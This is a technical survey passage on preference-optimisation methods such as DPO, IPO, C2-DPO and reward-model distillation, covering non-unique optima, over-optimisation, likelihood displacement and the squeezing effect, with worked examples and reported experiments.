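where $\mu$ is the distribution that supplies the compared responses and $\Psi$ is any function that never decreases. Choosing $\Psi(q) = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$ gives back RLHF if the Bradley–Terry model holds, because $\Psi(\sigma(r - r')) = r - r'$. This function has no upper limit. Raising a win probability from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to it, raising one from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.31, and a certain win is worth infinity.

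Their method, IPO, uses the identity function $\Psi(q) = q$ instead. The reward of a response is then its average win rate against $\mu$, written $p(y)$, which lies between 0 and 1. The closed-form solution becomes $\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{p(y)/\beta}$. Let

$$h_\pi(y, y') = \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - \log \frac{\pi(y')}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')}$$

be the difference between two log-ratios, which is the margin divided by $\beta$. For the optimal policy, $h_{\pi^*}(y,y') = (p(y) - p(y'))/\beta$. One could therefore find the policy by least squares, fitting $h_\pi$ to the right-hand side over pairs drawn from $\mu$.

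The win rates are unknown, however, so Azar and colleagues replace $p(y) - p(y')$ with the label $I$, which is 1 if $y$ won and 0 if it lost. They prove that this changes the expected loss only by a constant, even though for a given pair $I$ averages to the chance that $y$ beats $y'$, not to a difference between two win rates. The replacement works because $h_\pi$ is a term for $y$ minus a term for $y'$, and the two responses are drawn independently from the same distribution. In the expected loss, each term is therefore multiplied only by the label's average over all possible opponents.

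Every recorded pair enters this loss twice, once in each order, with label 1 for the winner and 0 for the loser. Adding the two gives

$$\tfrac12\Big[\big(h_\pi - \tfrac1\beta\big)^2 + h_\pi^2\Big] = \Big(h_\pi - \tfrac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2 + \tfrac{1}{4\beta^2}, \qquad h_\pi = h_\pi(y_w, y_l).$$

The last term is constant, so IPO amounts to regressing the log-ratio difference on the fixed target $1/(2\beta)$. In terms of the margin, the target is 1/2. (The version applied earlier to a, b and c aims for a margin of 1, which is equivalent to running this one with half the $\beta$.)

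If a share $q$ of the labels on a pair favours a, the best margin is $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$ under DPO and $q - \frac12$ under IPO. With equal reference probabilities and $\beta = 1$, the two losses compare as follows:

| Labels won by a | DPO margin | IPO margin | a's share of the pair's probability, DPO | The same, IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1, or 4 of 4 | Infinite | 0.50 | 100% | 62% |
| 3 of 4 | $\log 3 \approx 1.10$ | 0.25 | 75% | 56% |
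| 2 of 4 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |

Under IPO, $\beta$ controls the optimum even when the labels are unanimous. In the first row, a's share is 99% at $\beta = 0.1$ and 51% at $\beta = 10$, while DPO gives 100% at both.

Azar and colleagues checked this by training small policies over three responses, with one label for each pair (a over b, b over c and a over c). DPO ended with all its probability on a for every $\beta$ they tried. IPO stayed near the uniform reference when $\beta$ was large. At $\beta = 1$, its exact optimum assigns probabilities of 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23 to a, b and c. At $\beta = 10$, all three probabilities are within about one percentage point of a third.

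The same three labels show a weakness of the fixed target. Without the label on a and c, IPO would set the margins of a over b and of b over c to 1/2 each, which puts a ahead of c by 1. Adding a label in which a beats c lowers that gap to 2/3, so more evidence that a is better brings the two closer together. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* proves that this happens for chains of any length. The target is 1/2 for every pair, however far apart the responses are in quality, but margins add up along a chain, so they cannot all equal 1/2. With many independently drawn pairs, the errors average out and the margins reflect win rates, as intended. If no pair shares a response with another, nothing averages out, and each fitted margin is just the fixed target of 1/2.

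### When IPO has one optimum

In their uniqueness theorem for IPO, Azar and colleagues assume that $\mu$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ have the same support, which is the set of responses a distribution can produce, and consider only policies with that support. They prove that the loss then has exactly one local minimum, which is also the global minimum.

The proof follows the one for DPO when sampling reaches every response, using the same graph Laplacian without the factor $\sigma'$. Squared error grows in both directions, so a finite minimum exists whichever responses won, and IPO doesn't need Ford's condition. IPO's optimum also has an explicit formula. DPO's generally doesn't when preferences depart from the Bradley–Terry model, and Chen and colleagues characterise it in that case only implicitly, by the condition that the derivatives are zero.

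The theorem's condition fails in the usual dataset, and IPO then constrains uncompared responses no more than DPO does. Azar and colleagues show this in an appendix with an example of three responses, one of which is never compared. If a always beats b and $\beta = 1$, the probabilities (0.62, 0.38, 0) and (0.00062, 0.00038, 0.999) both minimise the loss. Their statement that IPO always regularises its solution towards the reference policy is true of the ratio between compared responses, but the loss does not limit how much probability moves from those responses to others.

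### One equation for two probabilities

Asadi and colleagues put these losses into a common form by treating each as a classifier that predicts which of two responses won. The classifier gives the winner a probability of $\sigma(m)$, where $m$ is the margin. Training compares this prediction with a target of $1 - \varepsilon$ for the winner and $\varepsilon$ for the loser:

| Method | Target for the winner | Loss |
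|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | Cross-entropy |
| cDPO | $1 - \varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon$ chosen in advance | Cross-entropy |
| IPO | $\sigma(1/2) \approx 0.62$ | Squared difference in log-odds |
| Distilled DPO | Computed from scores for the two responses | Squared difference in log-odds |

In this view, DPO's margins are infinite because its target is exactly 1. Any smaller target gives a finite margin. cDPO assumes that a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is wrong, so it lowers the target to $1-\varepsilon$ and keeps the same loss function.

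A finite target still doesn't determine the policy. Setting the prediction equal to the target and solving for the policy gives

$$\pi(y_w) = \eta\, \pi(y_l), \qquad \eta = \left(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\right)^{1/\beta} \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)},$$

which is one equation for two unknown probabilities. Take $\beta = 1$, $\varepsilon = 1/11$ and reference probabilities of 0.02 for the winner and 0.01 for the loser. The target odds are then 10, the reference odds are 2, and $\eta = 20$. Two of the solutions are:

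| | Winner | Loser | All other responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| First solution | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.58 |
| Second solution | 0.004 | 0.0002 | 0.9958 |

Both solutions have zero loss under the squared difference in log-odds. Both responses become more likely in the first solution, where the loser's probability doubles, and less likely in the second, where the winner's falls to a fifth of its earlier value. (Asadi and colleagues print the second solution as (0.001, 0.0002), but that ratio is 5 rather than 20, so it doesn't satisfy their equation.) The loser's probability can't exceed 1/21, because the winner's is 20 times as large and the two can't sum to more than one. Both probabilities can be arbitrarily close to zero.

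Asadi and colleagues also show that the DPO loss doesn't reveal which KL penalty it came from. Suppose the penalty in the RLHF objective sums only over the compared responses instead of over all of them. For a compared response, the optimal policy is then

$$\pi(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{(r(y) - \nu)/\beta - 1},$$

where $\nu$ is the same for all responses to the prompt and is at least as large as the highest reward among the uncompared ones. Subtracting the log-ratios of two compared responses cancels $\nu$, and out comes the ordinary DPO loss.

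The two penalties lead to very different policies. In the earlier example, A, B and C have rewards 0, 1 and 2. If raters compare only A and B, the optimal probabilities with the full penalty are still 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. With the partial penalty, they are about 0.02, 0.04 and 0.93, because C can gain probability without being penalised. B is 1.63 times as likely as A in both policies, so they have the same DPO loss.

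More generally, under the partial penalty, any compared response whose reward doesn't exceed the best uncompared reward keeps at most $1/e$, or about 37%, of its reference probability. Asadi and colleagues offer this as a hint at why the likelihood of both responses tends to fall during DPO training. It is only a hint, because the policy that is optimal under the full penalty minimises the DPO loss just as well.

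### Fixing the pair's total

The obvious repair is to supply a second equation. Asadi and colleagues require that

$$\varphi\big(\pi(y_w)\big) + \varphi\big(\pi(y_l)\big) = \varphi\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)\big) + \varphi\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)\big)$$

for some monotonic function $\varphi$. The two probabilities then can't move in the same direction, and they prove that at a solution with $\varepsilon < 1/2$ the winner rises above its reference probability and the loser falls below its own. They try the logarithm, which preserves the product of the two probabilities, and the identity, which preserves their sum. In the example with a ratio of 20, each condition leaves a single solution:

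| Quantity held at its reference value | Winner | Loser |
|---|---|---|
| Product, 0.0002 | 0.063 | 0.0032 |
| Sum, 0.03 | 0.029 | 0.0014 |

The winner is more than twice as likely under one condition as under the other, and the label gives no reason to prefer either. Each condition also causes problems for some pairs. If the sum is fixed, the winner can gain at most the loser's reference probability, which may be negligible for long responses. For example, a winner with a reference probability of $10^{-40}$ gains practically nothing from a loser at $10^{-60}$. If the product is fixed, the winner's probability rises by the same factor as the loser's falls, which can be impossible when the responses are already likely. With reference probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3 and the same target odds of 10, the winner would need a probability of 1.58.

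The method that they test, C2-DPO, turns the condition into a penalty. For the logarithm, the loss on a pair is

$$-\log \sigma(\hat r_w - \hat r_l) + \frac{\lambda}{\beta^2}\big(\hat r_w + \hat r_l\big)^2,$$

where $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ are the implicit rewards and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. It discourages policies in which both implicit rewards are large and negative, which is what happens when both responses lose most of their probability.

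This loss keeps DPO's target of 1, which changes the optimum. The first term still falls as the margin grows, and the penalty is zero as long as $\hat r_w = -\hat r_l$. The winner's probability therefore rises until it is limited by the maximum of 1. In the example, with the penalty strength used in the experiments ($\lambda = 2 \times 10^{-4}$), a tabular policy trained to convergence would give the winner more than 99.9% of the probability. The identity version stops with the winner at a probability of 0.03 and the loser at zero, so its margin is still infinite. *Rethinking DPO* proposes a bounded variant of DPO whose optimum gives the winner a probability of exactly 1 and the loser 0. This also fixes their total probability, but preferring a to b doesn't imply that a is the only acceptable answer.

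The experiments stop far short of these optima. Asadi and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr-7B-SFT on UltraFeedback, a dataset of 64,000 prompts with one pair each. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then compared its answers with those of a DPO-trained model on 200 held-out prompts. They tested four versions of C2-DPO, using either condition with an absolute or a squared penalty. All four beat DPO, and the versions with the logarithmic condition did best. C2-DPO also beat DPO on a 13-billion-parameter model and on summaries of Reddit posts. On MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions graded by GPT-4, it beat DPO and three other methods meant to stop probabilities from collapsing.

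These results are encouraging, but with 200 prompts a win rate has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. They also don't establish that fixing the total caused the improvement, since other penalties that slow the policy's movement might have had the same effect. Asadi and colleagues say it isn't clear which unseen responses gain probability under DPO, so it is hard to say how much harm the penalty prevents.

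### Distilling a reward model

Another repair replaces the common target with one for each pair. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* first trains a reward model $r$ on the preference data and then fits the policy to it by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) - \beta\, h_\pi(y_1,y_2)\big)^2\Big].$$

Distillation means training one model to reproduce the outputs of another. IPO is the special case in which the reward model gives every winner 1 and every loser 0.

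A real reward model can do better than that because it pools labels across pairs. If raters nearly always reject answers with a certain kind of factual error, the model learns a large gap for pairs that differ in this way. If raters are split over bullet points, it learns a small gap for pairs that differ in those. A single label doesn't show the size of a gap, so the model learns the size from the labels on other pairs that it treats as similar.

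The reward model's own gaps would still grow without limit if it were flexible enough and trained for long enough. The paper points out that any reward model with finite scores gives finite targets, but the margins of any DPO policy are also finite once training stops. The case for distillation must therefore depend on reward models being easier to regularise and better at generalising than the implicit reward that DPO learns. The paper cites earlier experiments to support this.

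Distillation can also address the missing equation. The paper proves that if the reference policy can produce every response and the distillation pairs cover every possible pair, the optimum is unique and equals the RLHF policy for $r$. Full coverage is still unattainable, but adding distillation pairs takes only computation, not human labels. A developer can generate new responses, score them with the reward model and connect them to the rest of the comparison graph. The new scores are only estimates, so their accuracy limits the quality of the policy.

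However, the paper suggests reusing the original preference pairs as the natural choice, which loses the advantage. If the reward model scores a higher than b by $\log 3$ and the policy is never trained on c's score, the optima are the same family $\pi_t$ as before.

### Several reward models and a penalty

Since one reward model may be wrong, the paper also considers a family $\mathcal S$ of plausible ones and looks for the policy that does best in the worst case:

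$$\max_\pi \min_{r \in \mathcal S} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

According to its theorem, the solution is the ideal policy for the family member whose ideal policy has the smallest divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$. The proof swaps the maximum and the minimum, which requires the family to contain all mixtures of its members. Suppose the family contains only two reward models, one scoring a above b by 1 and the other scoring b above a by 1. With equal reference probabilities, the most cautious policy is the reference itself, which is ideal for the average of the two models but not for either one.

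In training, the method fits the policy to whichever reward model it already matches best and adds $\gamma\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$ to the loss. The same penalty can be added directly to DPO. For example, if a beats b once, c is never compared, the reference probabilities are equal, $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, the unique optimum for (a, b, c) is about (0.65, 0.02, 0.33). The penalty keeps the margin between a and b finite and keeps c at its reference probability.

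That result depends on computing the penalty over all three responses. In its analysis of optima, the paper approximates the penalty using only the responses in the preference pairs. Averaging over a and b alone changes the optimum in the example to about (0.95, 0.05, 0), so c's probability falls from a third to zero even though the label hasn't changed.

The main experiment tests whether these methods withstand misleading data. The researchers trained a reward model on human preferences between summaries, treated it as the truth and used it to relabel every pair. They then selected training sets of 30,000 pairs, varying how often the longer summary won from 20% to 80% of the time, compared with 61% in the full data. When longer summaries won half the time or less, all the distillation methods beat both DPO and IPO, and an ensemble of five reward models generally did best. When longer summaries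 won more than 60% of the time, distilling a single reward model worked best. DPO with the penalty but without distillation did no better than the distillation methods.

The ensemble used information that the labels didn't provide. Its five reward models were trained on subsets in which the longer summary won 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 80% of the time, so whoever chose the subsets already suspected that length was misleading. When the data favoured short summaries, the trained policy often agreed most with a reward model biased towards long ones. An ensemble of different checkpoints of one reward model, which lacks that information, brought no gain.

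Replacing infinite targets with finite ones made little difference on Anthropic's helpfulness data, where the researchers introduced no bias, probably because DPO training had stopped well before its margins became extreme. With Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge, win rates against the model before preference training were 65.8% for the ensemble method, 65.6% for the single reward model and 64.2% for DPO. In direct comparison with DPO, the ensemble won 49.7% of the time and lost 46.9%, while the single reward model won 48.2% and lost 48.2%.

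## Which optimum training reaches

A training run follows the gradient from one starting policy, so it ends at a single policy even when the loss has infinitely many optima. In the example with responses a, b and c, each response has a score $z$, and the policy is proportional to $e^z$. Training starts from the uniform reference policy, with $\beta = 1$ and three of four labels favouring a over b. The DPO loss depends only on $z_a - z_b$, so each gradient step raises $z_a$, lowers $z_b$ by the same amount and leaves $z_c$ unchanged. Training ends with scores of $\tfrac12 \log 3$, $-\tfrac12 \log 3$ and 0, which give probabilities of 0.52, 0.17 and 0.30.

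Every gradient of the loss is a linear combination of the rows of the comparison matrix. Gradient descent on a tabular policy therefore leaves the component of the scores in the matrix's null space unchanged from the starting policy.

A real network shares parameters between responses, so c's score does move. Suppose the network represents c so much like b, or so much like a, that the two scores always change together:

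| Starting policy | c's score during training | Final probabilities of a, b, c |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Stays the same | 0.52, 0.17, 0.30 |
| Uniform | Moves with b's | 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 |
| Uniform | Moves with a's | 0.43, 0.14, 0.43 |
| (0.05, 0.05, 0.90) | Stays the same | 0.09, 0.03, 0.89 |

All four policies reach the lowest possible loss. In the third row, *c* gains probability because the network treats it like *a*, although nobody has compared the two.

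*What Matters in Data for DPO?* includes a theorem that a gradient step on the DPO loss leaves the probability of an uncompared response unchanged. In the first row, c's score stays the same, but its probability falls from 0.33 to 0.30 because the probabilities have to sum to one. With shared parameters, the score can change too.

The result also depends on when training stops. If the only label is a win for a, the margin grows as long as training continues. In the tabular case, stopping at a margin of 2 gives (0.67, 0.09, 0.24), and stopping at 6 gives about (0.95, 0, 0.05).

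### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation means that a model gets worse while the quantity it is trained to optimise keeps improving. It was already known in classical RLHF, where a policy can exploit errors in a separate reward model. In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues looked for it in methods without one. They trained Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of $\beta$. They then measured how often GPT-4 judged a model's summary better than the one in the dataset.

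With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as models moved further from the reference policy. When $\beta$ was small, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter models did best after training on a quarter of the data, then got worse while their KL divergence kept growing. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately. IPO was less prone to the problem, and the largest model trained with it showed little or no decline.

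Rafailov and colleagues fitted the win rates with a formula that earlier researchers had used for classical RLHF,

$$R(d) = d\,(k_1 - k_2 \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})},$$

where $k_1$ and $k_2$ are constants. With both positive, it peaks at $\log d = k_1/k_2 - 1$. The formula halved the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ did about as well. The data therefore support a hump better than they support this particular curve.

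The usual training statistics were poor predictors of quality. Implicit-reward accuracy, the share of pairs in which the preferred response has a higher implicit reward than the rejected one, had little or no correlation with the win rate for DPO and SLiC. IPO showed a weak correlation, but only because larger models did better on both measures. The loss didn't predict quality either.

Non-uniqueness makes this result unsurprising. Accuracy and loss depend only on margins between compared responses, and all four policies in the table have the same margin between a and b. A model can move probability to uncompared responses, good or bad, without changing accuracy or loss. But this doesn't show that non-uniqueness caused the decline, since the models could also have been fitting noise or biases in the labels.

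Length was one such bias. Rafailov and colleagues regressed the implicit reward of each model's own summaries on their length and found that length explained more of the variation for smaller models and for models that $\beta$ kept close to the reference. They suggest that a model with limited capacity relies more on simple features. This is an observed example of the third row of the table, where responses nobody compared gain probability because they share a feature with past winners. Penalising length during training changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence, but the models still over-optimised.

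### When the preferred response becomes less likely

DPO often lowers the probability of both the preferred response and the rejected one. Razin, Malladi and colleagues call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

Displacement can't occur in a tabular policy trained on a single pair, because training raises $z_a$ and lowers $z_b$ by the same amount, which always makes a more likely. Displacement therefore requires shared parameters, or other labels that count against a.

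A short calculation shows what kind of sharing is needed. Let $s_w$ and $s_l$ be the gradients of the winner's and the loser's log-probability with respect to the network's parameters. A small DPO step moves the parameters in the direction $s_w - s_l$, so the log-probabilities change in proportion to

$$\text{winner: } \|s_w\|^2 - s_w \cdot s_l, \qquad \text{loser: } s_w \cdot s_l - \|s_l\|^2.$$

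The first minus the second is $\|s_w - s_l\|^2$, which is never negative, so the margin never shrinks. But the winner's probability falls whenever $s_w \cdot s_l$ exceeds $\|s_w\|^2$. This requires the two gradients to point in similar directions and the loser's to be longer. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (2026) analyses a wider class of losses and similarly concludes that the outcome depends on how strongly the loss pushes each response and how closely their gradients align.

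Similar directions are the part that Razin and colleagues study. To make the analysis tractable, they treat the network's internal vectors as if training could adjust them freely. Let $H_w$ and $H_l$ be the sums of these vectors over the tokens of the two responses. Their measure of similarity, the centred hidden embedding similarity or CHES score, is

$$H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2,$$

which has the same form as the condition above.

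"Unintentional Unalignment" reports experiments that trained models on sets of 512 preference pairs from UltraFeedback. The pairs were chosen by CHES score, which measures how similar the model's hidden embeddings of the two responses are. The higher the scores in a set, the more probability the preferred responses lost, and in the lowest-scoring sets they gained probability. Edit distance, which measures differences in the text itself, didn't predict the outcome. The similarity of two responses therefore depends on how the model represents them, and it can be hard to see by reading the pair.

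Preference training can shift probability to a response opposite in meaning to the preferred one. Suppose a model has one internal number $h$, and each token's score is a constant plus $h$ times a fixed number for that token: 1 for *Yes*, −1 for *No* and −2 for *Never*. Training the model to prefer *No* to *Never* increases $h$, because $-1 - (-2) = +1$ is positive, and increasing $h$ raises the score of *Yes*.

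| | *No* | *Never* | *Yes* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| After $h$ rises by 1 | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.67 |

The odds of *No* over *Never* have risen from 7 to 19, as the label requires, and *Yes* has taken most of the probability.

Razin and colleagues saw this in real models. They trained each model on a single prompt with one-token answers, after supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer *No* to *Never*, the probability of *No* fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and the probability of *Yes* rose. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer *Sure* to *Yes*, the probability of *Sure* fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and the tokens that became more likely included *No* and *Never*. Displacement also occurred when they used IPO and when they skipped the supervised fine-tuning. Some of it was harmless, such as a shift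 from *Yes* to *yes*.

These experiments rule out explanations that depend on long responses or on conflicts between training examples. Larger datasets can still make displacement worse. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, one gradient step on an isolated pair raised the winner's probability, lowered the loser's and barely changed that of a third, unrelated response. On larger datasets, the paper reports spillover between responses with related meanings and suggests that this contributes to displacement.

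### Why the loser's gradient can be larger

The other half of the condition is that the loser's gradient has to be longer than the winner's. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, trace displacement to an imbalance of this kind. If $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the two probabilities, the derivatives of the DPO loss satisfy

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi_l} \Big/ \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi_w} = -\frac{\pi_w}{\pi_l}.$$

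When the winner has probability 0.1 and the loser 0.001, the DPO loss is 100 times as sensitive to the loser's probability as to the winner's. As the loser's probability $\pi_l$ goes to zero with $\beta$ below 1, the derivative of the loss with respect to $\pi_l$ goes to infinity, while the derivative with respect to the winner's probability goes to zero. Yan and colleagues conclude that DPO gradually turns into a method for suppressing rejected responses.

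The imbalance is smaller than this argument implies, because training doesn't adjust the probabilities directly. The two derivatives are equal and opposite with respect to the log-probabilities, and the softmax that turns a network's scores into probabilities cancels the factor that would otherwise become infinite.

The imbalance between the preferred and rejected responses' gradients arises in the softmax. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to the scores is close to zero if the model already predicts that token with near certainty, and its length is about 1 or more if the token is very unlikely. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses makes their tokens predictable. A rejected response full of unlikely tokens then has a much longer gradient, so displacement becomes possible if the two gradients also point in similar directions. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*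 (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) reports a result that fits this explanation, that longer supervised fine-tuning before DPO made the later fall in likelihood worse.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland also ask where the lost probability goes. They tracked many kinds of response during DPO, including paraphrases of the winner and of the loser, and found that all of them became less likely. They attribute this to what they call the squeezing effect, which occurs whenever training pushes down one output of a softmax.

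Take a gradient step that lowers the log-probability of one token. With a step size of 1, it lowers that token's score by one minus its probability, and raises every other token's score by that other token's own probability. The most likely token therefore gets the biggest boost:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.010 |
| After pushing down token 4 | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
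| After pushing down token 1 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.011 |

In the second row, token 1 gains 0.09, but less than 0.01 of that comes from the token the step was meant to suppress. The rest comes from tokens 2 and 3, which the step did not target. In the last row, the step suppresses the token that was already most likely, and the other three all gain.

This is why the source of the rejected responses matters. Responses written by people or other models are often unlikely under the policy, like token 4, while responses the policy generated tend to be more likely. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that process images and text, also attributes the problem to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already separates from the preferred ones but that still produce a large, noisy gradient.

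Squeezing doesn't occur in every DPO update. When the winner and the loser differ in a single token, DPO pushes one token up and the other down in the same context. The effects on the remaining tokens cancel exactly, which leaves the simple rule from the tabular example. In longer responses, the tokens after the first difference follow different text, so the cancellation is no longer exact and squeezing can occur. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) studies squeezing by treating the rejected term as ordinary training with a negative learning rate, which isolates the effect but leaves out the cancellation.

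Ren and Sutherland used DPO to train Pythia and Qwen models on 5,000 preference pairs. At each position in the preferred response, they recorded the token to which the model gave the highest probability, given the preceding text. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs, while nearly everything else fell. Each token was predicted from the preferred response's text instead of the model's own earlier choices, so together the tokens don't form an answer the model would write. The rise does show that the model was giving more probability to tokens it already ranked highest. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this could explain why some models repeat phrases after preference training.

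Probability can therefore move to tokens whose representations align with the difference between winner and loser, as with *Yes*, or to whatever the model already favoured. In a toy experiment by Yan and colleagues, it moved to responses outside the data. A small network chose among ten responses to each of four prompts, and two of the ten responses never appeared in the preference data. The preferred responses gained probability at first and then lost it, while the two unseen responses gained probability.

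### Does the fall do harm?

Rafailov and colleagues argue that some fall is to be expected. Developers usually fine-tune the reference policy on the preferred responses first, so those responses look roughly like samples from it. In that case,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_w}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)\big] \approx -\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta).$$

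The right-hand side starts at zero and is never positive, so any change to the policy lowers the average, whether or not the change is an improvement. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, moving from the reference (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) to the ideal policy (0.18, 0.29, 0.53) lowers the average by 0.33. In the summarisation experiments, win rates rose at first as this average fell, and declined only after it fell further.

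This is a good argument against treating every fall as a failure, but it doesn't show that a fall is safe, because you can't tell from the average which responses gained.

The refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues is the clearest case of harm. They took two models that already refused most unsafe requests and tried to make them refuse more. Each model generated two responses to every unsafe prompt in the SORRY-Bench benchmark, and a judge model marked each response as a refusal or not. Refusals counted as better, and a reward model broke ties. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so most of the training pairs ranked one refusal above another.

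After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. Since the only aim of training was refusal, a trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the drop. The models generated the responses themselves, so training on a model's own responses isn't enough to prevent harmful displacement.

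A large fall in a response's likelihood can be much less serious than it looks, because it may reflect a change to only a few words. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) examined individual tokens in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after DPO training. Most tokens' log-probabilities changed by less than 2.5 in either direction, but the worst token in a response typically fell by about 10. A fall of that size in one token makes the whole response about 22,000 times less likely, even if the model would still write almost everything else in it.

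Their results on quality are mixed. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 judges responses to open-ended instructions, with a correction for length. The numbers in brackets are the average change, in points, on seven benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning.

| Model | Before | DPO | DPO plus supervised term | N-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 18.8 | 21.7 (−3.3) | 4.1 (+0.5) | 25.0 (+3.0) |
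| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 18.2 | 23.7 (−2.8) | 20.1 (+3.9) | 25.5 (−1.0) |
| OLMo-7B-SFT | 4.5 | 9.0 (−1.6) | 2.7 (−4.9) | 9.9 (+0.7) |

DPO improved the open-ended answers of all three models but lowered all three benchmark averages. One likely reason is that an open-ended instruction has many good answers, so probability lost by the preferred answer can easily move to another good one. This is less likely for a reasoning question, which has few good answers. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) gives this explanation for earlier reports that DPO harms mathematics and reasoning. The explanation can't fully account for these results, since Llama's score on the knowledge test MMLU rose by 4.7 points while its score on the easier half of ARC, a set of school science questions, fell by 9.5.

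N-DPO adds a penalty that keeps the pair's combined probability, adjusted for length, close to its reference value. It is related to the constrained loss of Asadi and colleagues, and it did better than DPO on both measures for all three models. The supervised term rewards the model for making the preferred response more likely. For Llama, it cut the win rate to less than a quarter of its starting value. *Rethinking DPO* suggests that this happens because, with a common choice of weights, the supervised term pushes on the preferred response at least ten times as strongly as DPO does, so the training can turn into imitation.

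Keeping the preferred response's likelihood steady doesn't rule out harm either. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 549 synthetic pairs about company filings, using a length-adjusted DPO loss with a supervised term. The preferred responses kept almost the same likelihood, and more than 96% of the growth in the margin came from the rejected responses becoming less likely. Yuan then tested three tasks:

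| Task | In the preference data? | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Calling a software tool in the right format | Yes | −3.5 |
| Extracting details of a filing | No | −0.6 |
| Assigning a question to one of five categories | No | −30 |

Training ruined one of the two tasks missing from the data but left the other, the filing task, almost intact, perhaps because it shared many companies and document sections with the training pairs. Yuan ran no comparison without the supervised term, so the experiment doesn't show which part of the loss caused the damage. It does show that monitoring the preferred responses would not have revealed it.

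Whether the likelihood falls or holds steady is therefore weak evidence, on its own, of whether training did harm. A fall seems most dangerous when both responses in a pair are acceptable for the same reason, as with two refusals, because the difference between them may have little to do with what makes them acceptable. It also matters more when few other answers are acceptable. Developers can check for harm by sampling from the trained model, including on tasks outside the preference data.

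### Separating the data from the training

Non-uniqueness and training dynamics both contribute to these results. Non-uniqueness explains why the loss doesn't rise when probability moves to an uncompared response, but not why the probability moves there. If training picked an optimum at random, repeated runs should give different results, yet in Yuan's study the category task suffered most in all eight runs, which started from the same checkpoint.

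The example with *Yes*, *No* and *Never* shows the two causes separately. With only the label preferring *No* to *Never*, $h$ keeps rising, so *Yes* keeps gaining probability. If we add one label preferring *No* to *Yes*, then with $\beta = 1$ the loss has a unique minimum at $h \approx -0.42$, where *No*, *Never* and *Yes* have probabilities of 0.75, 0.16 and 0.09. The added label keeps *No* from losing probability to *Yes*, but *Never* also gains, even though the only label involving it prefers *No*. *Never* gains because changing the shared number $h$ to lower *Yes* also raises *Never*.

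Yan and colleagues also varied the starting point while holding the comparisons fixed. In their toy experiment, the preferred and rejected responses each started at a probability of either 0.12 or 0.02. The starting policy was also the reference, but the DPO loss uses only the ratio of the two reference probabilities, which is 1 in both cases, so the loss is the same function of the policy. Probability spread only mildly to unseen responses when training started from 0.12, and the best response reached a probability of about 0.6. They report that starting from unlikely responses makes this spread worse.

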